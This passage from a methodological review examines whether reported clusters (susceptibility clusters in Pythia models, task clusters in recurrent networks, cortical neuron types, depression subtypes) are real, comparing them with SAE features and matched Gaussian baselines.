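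5. Repeat from a new token until fewer than 0.1% of the tokens remain.

This gave 510 clusters averaging 976 tokens each. Some separated different uses of one token, such as an asterisk for multiplication and an asterisk for italics, or opening and closing quotation marks. Others grouped different tokens with the same role, such as the variable names h, u and y after a multiplication sign.

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the labels, and the researchers reviewed them. The researchers also checked 30 random members from each of 12 clusters. More than 90% of the sampled members fitted the theme in seven clusters, and fewer than 75% fitted in only one. Because the check covered only members, it did not test whether a label distinguishes its cluster from others. At least five clusters consist mainly of prepositions, so the label "prepositions" could fit one of them perfectly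 without distinguishing it from the rest.

The algorithm as listed accepts groups based on their size and sets no upper limit on conductance, so it may cut clusters from the edge of a continuous cloud of points. Running it on a matched Gaussian would show how many clusters it finds in data without gaps.

Gordon and colleagues tested whether the altered weights need to favour low error. When they altered the weights with plain Gaussian noise instead, the algorithm still found 288 clusters. These were smaller, averaging 567 tokens, and their tokens were less varied. Opening and closing quotation marks were no longer separated. The original method therefore captures distinctions that random noise misses, but many clusters don't depend on that method.

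### Matching 259 clusters to SAE features

No SAEs were available for the smallest model, so Gordon and colleagues used SAEs on three layers of Pythia-70M, a larger relative. They took up to 30 members of each cluster, each with the surrounding 60 tokens of text. A feature counted as unusually active on a member if its activation there was at least 0.1 and in the top tenth for that passage. A feature matched the cluster if it was unusually active on at least 80% of the members.

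By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a matching feature. To check that the features were specific, the researchers tested each one on members of 20 other clusters chosen at random. Nearly all the features were unusually active on fewer than 5% of those members. A feature that fires on 5% of tokens would almost never fire on 24 of 30 by chance, so few of the matches can be coincidences.

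A shared token can produce a match between a cluster and a feature. If a cluster consists of the word "and" in various sentences, any feature that detects "and" will match it and will rarely fire on members of other clusters. One feature in the second layer is the match for four different clusters of "and", which shows that these tokens have something in common, but not that they form four groups. Another feature matches the variable name v in mathematics problems, the LaTeX command "usepackage" and part of the email paths in a collection from the company Enron, so a match with it is little help in working out what any one cluster means.

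For a stricter baseline, researchers could replace each cluster with random occurrences of the same tokens from the whole dataset and search for a matching feature again. If half of these artificial groups also had a match, the tokens alone would account for the 50.8% figure.

### Persistence in larger Pythia models

Gordon and colleagues also took the clusters from the smallest model and measured their conductance using susceptibilities from five larger models, with up to 1.4 billion weights. The clusters had conductance well below 1 in every model, while random sets of tokens stayed near 1. Tokens that were similar in the small model therefore tend to be similar in the larger ones. This is stronger evidence that the clusters are reproducible than that they are separate, because random sets are scattered across the whole graph, and any compact region of a continuous cloud would also have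 conductance below 1. A better comparison would be groups of the same size, each made up of a random token and its nearest neighbours.

Clustering the larger models from scratch gave only 241 to 358 clusters. Gordon and colleagues suggest that measurements may be noisier in larger models, and that these models may respond to more patterns at once, which would make the groups less distinct.

### How independent two methods are

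Susceptibilities measure how a model's errors change when its weights change, while SAEs describe its activations with the weights fixed. A flaw in one method, such as an SAE splitting one concept into several features, need not affect the other, so agreement between them is evidence that the result is not an artefact of one method. The two Pythia models were also trained separately, so accidents of a single training run are unlikely to explain the agreement.

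But both models learned from the Pile, with the same way of dividing text into tokens, and the comparison used text from the Pile as well. According to the theory in *Towards Spectroscopy*, a token's susceptibilities are a sum over patterns in the text:

$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar{\chi}.$$

The weights $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ measure how strongly each pattern accounts for $y$ following $x$, and they depend only on the text. The terms that depend on the model are $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$, its response to each pattern, and $\bar{\chi}$, a constant that makes the average zero. Two models that respond to many of the same patterns will produce similar groups, even if they process those patterns differently.

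Methods can also share mathematics. Michaud and colleagues' gradient clusters and the susceptibility clusters both depend on how errors respond to changes in the weights. Gordon and colleagues note that the two would be formally related under simplifying conditions. A match between them would therefore be weaker evidence than a match between either one and an SAE.

Running both methods on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of their agreement comes from the text alone.

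## Cluster findings that later work narrowed or reversed

Researchers seldom retest published clusters, but they have done so for groups of neurons in recurrent networks, types of neuron in the brain and subtypes of depression. The last two cases concern living brains, but the same tests work on artificial networks.

### Task clusters in recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, neurons feed back into each other, so activity can persist after an input ends. Yang and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks of 256 neurons to perform 20 tasks that neuroscientists give to animals. In a typical task, the network receives a direction on a circle and must output that direction or the opposite one, sometimes after a delay. An extra input indicates which task to perform.

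Yang and colleagues measured each neuron's task variance, which is how much its activity varies between the stimuli of a given task. They divided each neuron's values for the 20 tasks by the largest and ran k-means on the resulting profiles. The ratio of distances between clusters to distances within them was highest at about 15 clusters. Each cluster was active in a subset of the tasks, and lesions confirmed that the clusters had different roles. For example, one served the tasks that require a response in the opposite direction.

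They then varied the network's settings, including the activation function, which turns a neuron's summed input into its activation. ReLU sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and softplus is a smooth version of it. Tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, and rectified tanh replaces its negative values with zero. More than 80% of the networks with ReLU or softplus had over five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh or rectified tanh had two clusters. Two was the lowest number the procedure could return, so these networks may have had no groups.

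The order of training mattered too. To compare two tasks, A and B, Yang and colleagues gave each neuron the score

$$\frac{V_A - V_B}{V_A + V_B},$$

where $V_A$ and $V_B$ are its task variances. The score is 1 for a neuron that responds only in task A and −1 for one that responds only in task B. They applied it to two decision tasks that differ in which of two stimuli the network must ignore. In networks that learned all tasks together, the scores had three peaks, near −1, 0 and 1. Removing the neurons near one end destroyed performance on one task and spared the other, while removing those in the middle harmed all the decision tasks.

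Other networks learned the tasks one after another, with a method that protects earlier learning. Their scores peaked strongly in the middle, with only minor peaks at the ends. Recordings from the frontal cortex of monkeys performing similar tasks also had a single broad peak. The original study already showed that the clusters depend on the activation function and the order of training.

Two peaks in this score would be weak evidence of two types of neuron. The score equals $\tanh(x/2)$, where $x = \ln(V_A/V_B)$, so it squeezes large ratios towards −1 or 1. If $x$ follows a single bell curve centred on zero, the score has two peaks whenever the standard deviation of $x$ is above $\sqrt{2}$, even though the neurons' preferences vary smoothly. But a single bell curve can't produce three peaks, so the result for the two decision tasks is better evidence of groups.

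### Dynamical motifs and the tanh networks

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, explained why removing a cluster impairs some tasks but not others. They trained networks on 15 similar tasks and divided each task into periods, such as stimulus, memory and response. They again found clusters of neurons, each active in periods that require a similar computation.

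Driscoll and colleagues then studied how activity moves through each network. A network stores a direction in a ring of stable states, one for each direction, and several tasks that require this memory share the same ring. They call such a reusable pattern a dynamical motif. When the response is due, the ring rotates into a position from which it can drive the output. Removing one cluster prevented most of this rotation but barely changed activity while the stimulus was present, and it impaired only tasks with a delayed response.

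The study also supports the claim that training produced the groups. Driscoll and colleagues measured which task periods used similar neurons for 48 combinations of settings. The pattern was more similar between trained networks than between trained and untrained ones, so shared inputs and architecture can't fully explain the similarity between trained networks.

According to Driscoll and colleagues, tanh networks contain similar clusters that do not line up with single neurons. Their explanation starts from the need to keep two computations from interfering, which a network can do by using perpendicular patterns of activity, $a$ and $b$. Two patterns are perpendicular if

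$$\sum_i a_i b_i = 0.$$

If no activation can be negative, two patterns are perpendicular only when every term in their dot product is zero. No neuron can then be active in both patterns, so the two computations use separate groups of neurons. A tanh network allows negative activations, so it can use the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular even though both neurons are active in both.

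Task variance can't detect this second arrangement. Suppose task A varies the strength of the first pattern and task B varies the strength of the second by the same amount. Both neurons then have the same variance in both tasks, so their profiles are identical and k-means can't separate them. But each neuron still has the same variance in any two tasks that use the same pattern. Comparing tasks can therefore reveal shared computations that comparing neurons misses, and Driscoll and colleagues found by this comparison that tanh networks resemble the others. Their finding is evidence that tasks share parts of the computation, but it does not show that the neurons of a tanh network form groups.

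Rectified tanh is a problem for this explanation because its values are never negative, yet it usually gave the minimum number of clusters in the earlier study. Yang and colleagues had instead distinguished functions that level off for large inputs from functions that don't. Driscoll and colleagues' explanation also assumes a penalty on activity, and the two studies used different penalties, which may account for some of the disagreement.

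Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, found that the activation function can change the computation itself. In one of their tasks, a network has to judge either motion or colour and ignore the other. ReLU networks inhibit the neurons that carry the irrelevant stimulus, whereas tanh networks drive those neurons onto the flat part of the activation curve, where more input doesn't change their output. An irrelevant stimulus stronger than any in training should therefore affect ReLU networks but not tanh networks, and simulations confirmed this.

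The activation function also affected what single neurons responded to. When Tolmachev and Engel plotted neurons by their responses, the neurons in ReLU networks formed a cross with continuously filled arms, while most neurons in tanh networks formed one large central group, with a few outliers. Some of this difference was already present in networks with random weights, and training increased it. The study doesn't test task clusters directly, because its networks did not learn 15 or 20 tasks at once, but it suggests that tanh and ReLU networks differ in more than how their activity is spread over neurons.

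Driscoll and colleagues again found clusters in ReLU and softplus networks, strengthened the evidence that they are learned, and explained how the networks use them. However, the clusters aren't reproducible across architectures, because learning many tasks doesn't generally sort single neurons into groups. It also remains uncertain how separate the clusters are. Driscoll and colleagues describe their threshold for dividing the tree of neurons into clusters as arbitrary, and they combined neighbouring clusters in two of their six lesion examples. The similarity between tasks also varied continuously.

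Newer work still uses the original procedure. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* clusters neurons by their normalised variance in five tasks and chooses the number of clusters, from 2 to 20, that gives the highest silhouette score. In a representative network, this gave three clusters of excitatory neurons and two of inhibitory ones. The same broad division into shared and specialised neurons appeared in all the study's networks, which is evidence of reproducibility. But because the search starts at two clusters, it would have divided the neurons even if they formed a continuum. A suitable baseline would draw the raw variances from a smooth distribution without groups, normalise them in the same way and cluster the result. Drawing normalised profiles directly from a Gaussian would be less suitable, because dividing by the largest value gives the profiles a shape that no Gaussian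 has.

### Functional types of neuron in the cortex

Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether neurons in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, come in distinct functional types. Raposo and colleagues (2014) found no such types in the posterior parietal cortex of rats, where neurons combined information about the stimulus and the choice in seemingly random proportions. Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) clustered neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats, an area involved in decisions, and found groups that each tracked one variable, such as the animal's confidence.

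Both sides have used a test called PAIRS or its later version, ePAIRS, which asks whether neurons have unusually similar neighbours. It has four steps:

1. Describe each neuron by a vector of its average responses in different conditions, usually reduced to a few dimensions.
2. Find the few neurons whose vectors point in the most similar directions, and average the angles to them.
3. Draw the same number of vectors from a single Gaussian cloud and repeat the calculation. In ePAIRS, the cloud has the same covariance as the real data, so an elongated cloud does not count as evidence of groups.
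4. Compare the two sets of angles. Smaller angles in the real data mean that neurons favour certain combinations of responses.

Neurons can pass this test without forming separate groups. For example, 200 response vectors could point to evenly spaced positions along the seam of a tennis ball. Each would be about 3° from its nearest neighbour, whereas 200 random directions would typically be about 7° from theirs. The test would show a clear departure from the Gaussian, even though the vectors lie along one continuous curve.

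*Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* applied ePAIRS to neurons in the medial prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex, describing each neuron by 16 average responses. In both areas, the distribution of neurons differed from the Gaussian (p < 0.001). The parietal result is the opposite of what Raposo and colleagues found in the same area. The results need not conflict, because the two studies used different tasks and a study with more neurons can detect a smaller departure from the Gaussian.

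Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, tested for groups of neurons more directly. They used recordings from 43 cortical regions in mice that turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen. Using the same task for every region removes one reason why earlier studies disagreed. For each neuron, they estimated how strongly it responded to eight variables, including the side of the image, the mouse's choice and the movement of its whiskers. They then ran k-means on these profiles within each region and computed the silhouette score. As a baseline, they repeated this on many samples of the same size from a matched Gaussian.

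When Posani and colleagues applied this test within single regions, they found clusters only in primary sensory areas, such as the primary visual cortex. Pooling neurons from several regions produced clusters that reflected the large-scale organisation of the cortex. Similarly, if an artificial network's layers respond differently on average, pooling their neurons may produce clusters that merely reproduce the layers, so researchers should also run the test within each layer.

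The work covers more than 14,000 units and was published in *Nature* in 2026. Fusi, a senior author, stresses that specialised neurons exist but are exceptions, according to *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute.

Finding that neurons are no more clustered than a Gaussian is weaker evidence than finding that they are, because noisy measurements can hide real groups. Suppose an area has two equally common types of neuron, whose averages differ by six times the standard deviation within a type. If the estimates add noise with a standard deviation three times as large as the one within a type, the measured averages lie only 1.9 standard deviations apart, and the two distributions merge into a single peak. Posani and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out neurons that their model predicted poorly, and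 the results held for different cutoffs.

One reply from researchers who believe in functional types is that a task that barely varies a mouse's confidence can't reveal neurons that specialise in confidence. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* reports that Fusi also accepts that neurons might respond differently in more emotional, realistic situations. But his colleague Paninski argues that studies reporting specialised cells typically used a single electrode and could overlook quieter neighbours with more mixed responses.

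Other recordings give the defenders some support. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* used silhouette plots and AMI, and found groups of neurons at several stages of a choice between juices. But just after the offer, the AMI was highest with fewer clusters than at other stages. Both measures can also give good results for a continuum cut into pieces. Salimian, Grier and Kaufman recorded nearly 40,000 neurons in the sensorimotor cortex of mice that reached for and grasped an object. They found four groups with characteristic responses, each with members in all the recorded areas. The groups therefore can't be a by-product of pooling areas that respond differently, but they could still be parts of a continuum.

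The defenders' best evidence comes from a measurement that was not used in the clustering. Hirokawa and colleagues identified orbitofrontal neurons that send signals to the striatum, a region deeper in the brain, and found that these neurons carried a sustained signal for one decision variable. This match between wiring and function would be unlikely if the clusters were arbitrary divisions of a continuum.

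Posani and colleagues' result overturns only the claim that clusters are separate, and only as a general rule for cortical areas. They studied different animals in a different task, so their result doesn't refute the groups that Hirokawa and colleagues found in rats. Comparing the rat data with the same Gaussian baseline would test those groups directly.

### Subtypes of depression

Drysdale and colleagues reported in 2017 that brain scans divide patients with depression into four subtypes. The subtypes differed in how well patients responded to magnetic brain stimulation, so they seemed useful for choosing treatments. Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, applied nearly the same procedure to 187 other patients and added tests that the first study had left out.

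The procedure starts with the strength of about 37,000 connections between brain regions and keeps the 150 that correlate most strongly with any of 17 symptoms. Canonical correlation analysis then finds a weighted sum of connections and a weighted sum of symptoms that correlate as strongly as possible. It finds a second pair of sums in the same way, uncorrelated with the first. Hierarchical clustering then groups patients by their scores on the two sums of connections.

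The two correlations were 0.99 and 0.97. The standard test gave p < 0.0001 but did not account for the selection of connections. When Dinga and colleagues shuffled the patients' symptoms and repeated the whole procedure, including the selection, correlations this high were common (p = 0.64 and 0.99). In patients left out of the fitting, the correlations averaged 0.07 and −0.07.

Near-perfect correlations are easy to get with so many variables. With 187 patients, 150 connections unrelated to a symptom would on average explain 150/186, or 81%, of its variance, a correlation of about 0.9. Choosing the connections for their correlation with the symptoms, and allowing any combination of the symptoms, raises the correlation further.

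The clustering had a similar problem. Drysdale and colleagues had chosen four clusters mainly because that number gave the highest value of the Calinski–Harabasz index,

$$\text{CH} = \frac{B/(k-1)}{W/(n-k)},$$

where $n$ is the number of patients, $B$ is the squared spread between the $k$ clusters and $W$ the squared spread within them. In the new data, three clusters were best, with an index of 109 and a silhouette score of 0.34. Dinga and colleagues then drew many samples of 187 points from a matched Gaussian and clustered each in the same way. Data without clusters often scored at least as high as the real data, with p = 0.45 for the index and p = 0.19 for the silhouette score.

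A calculation by hand gives nearly the same index. The two scores are uncorrelated, so the matched Gaussian is a round cloud once both are scaled to the same variance. Cutting this cloud into three equal wedges leaves 46.3% of the squared spread within the wedges. For 187 points, that gives an index of (0.537/2)/(0.463/184), or about 107. The patients' index was 109, almost the same as for this cloud, which has no clusters.

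The clusters were also unstable. When Dinga and colleagues left out one patient at a time and repeated the whole procedure, the patients' positions and cluster assignments changed. Drysdale and colleagues had tested stability only after selecting the connections and computing the scores, so their test did not cover the steps that varied most.

Dinga and colleagues do not call their study a direct replication. Their patients had depression, an anxiety disorder or both, and some were in remission, whereas the original patients had depression that had resisted treatment. The two studies also measured symptoms with different questionnaires. The critique doesn't refute another result from the original study, which assigned 92 further patients to the subtypes by their scans alone and found that the resulting groups had symptoms similar to those of the original groups.

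That evidence supports a relation between brain connections and symptoms, but that relation does not require four separate types. The chance of responding to treatment might change smoothly along the two scores, in which case doctors would do better to use the scores themselves. With four types, two nearly identical patients on opposite sides of a boundary might have predicted chances of 80% and 20%. The claim that the types are separate therefore lost its support, and the full procedure was not reproducible in the new data either. It remains unknown whether the original patients formed clusters.

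### Causes of the reversals

| Case | What fell or narrowed | What remained | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task clusters in recurrent networks | Reproducibility across activation functions and orders of training | Learned origin and use in ReLU and softplus networks | The main result came from one kind of network |
| Functional types in cortex | Separation within most areas | Clusters in primary sensory areas and across areas | Results from a few areas did not generalise, and many neurons vary continuously |
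| Subtypes of depression | Support for separation, and reproducibility of the procedure in new patients | Possibly a continuous relation between brain connections and symptoms | The original analysis had no baseline without clusters |

A missing baseline is the easiest of these causes to avoid. Dinga and colleagues tested the clusters without new scans, using only the two scores and a random number generator. The permutation test of the correlations took more work because it had to repeat every step that had used the symptoms. The same false result would have passed a test whose baseline started after those steps.

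Relying on one architecture or dataset is harder to fix, because researchers have to train more networks or collect more data. Researchers weakened their claim that pruned networks are modular after testing more kinds of network, and BERT's neurons appeared to have different meanings in different text datasets. Repeating either original analysis on the same networks and data would not have revealed the problem.

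Treating a continuum as a set of distinct types can mislead researchers even when their measurements are accurate. In the network that decodes radio signals, for example, activity did follow signal quality, and only the boundaries between groups were arbitrary. The depression subtypes may be similar, if the relation between brain connections and symptoms holds in new patients.

The lesion results in recurrent networks held up better than the claims about gaps or generality, probably because a lesion test does not require a group with clear boundaries. This is only one example, and cases chosen because a claim was later narrowed cannot show how often cluster findings fail.

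### Few direct reanalyses of language models

Direct reanalyses of published clusters in language models are rare, even in 2025 and 2026. The closest studies are by Heap and colleagues, on randomised models, and by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, on the geometry of concepts. They test related claims but not clusters.

SAE feature activations are never negative, and training limits how many features are active at once. Driscoll and colleagues expect separate computations in recurrent networks to use separate neurons under similar conditions. An SAE might therefore divide a model's activity into cleaner groups than the model itself has. Nobody seems to have tested this, for example by clustering features from a dictionary that allows negative activations.

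Li and colleagues' lobes, the HDBSCAN clusters of feature directions and the susceptibility clusters in Pythia remain open findings. The original papers do not report running the same clustering on data drawn from a matched Gaussian, and no later study has refuted the findings.
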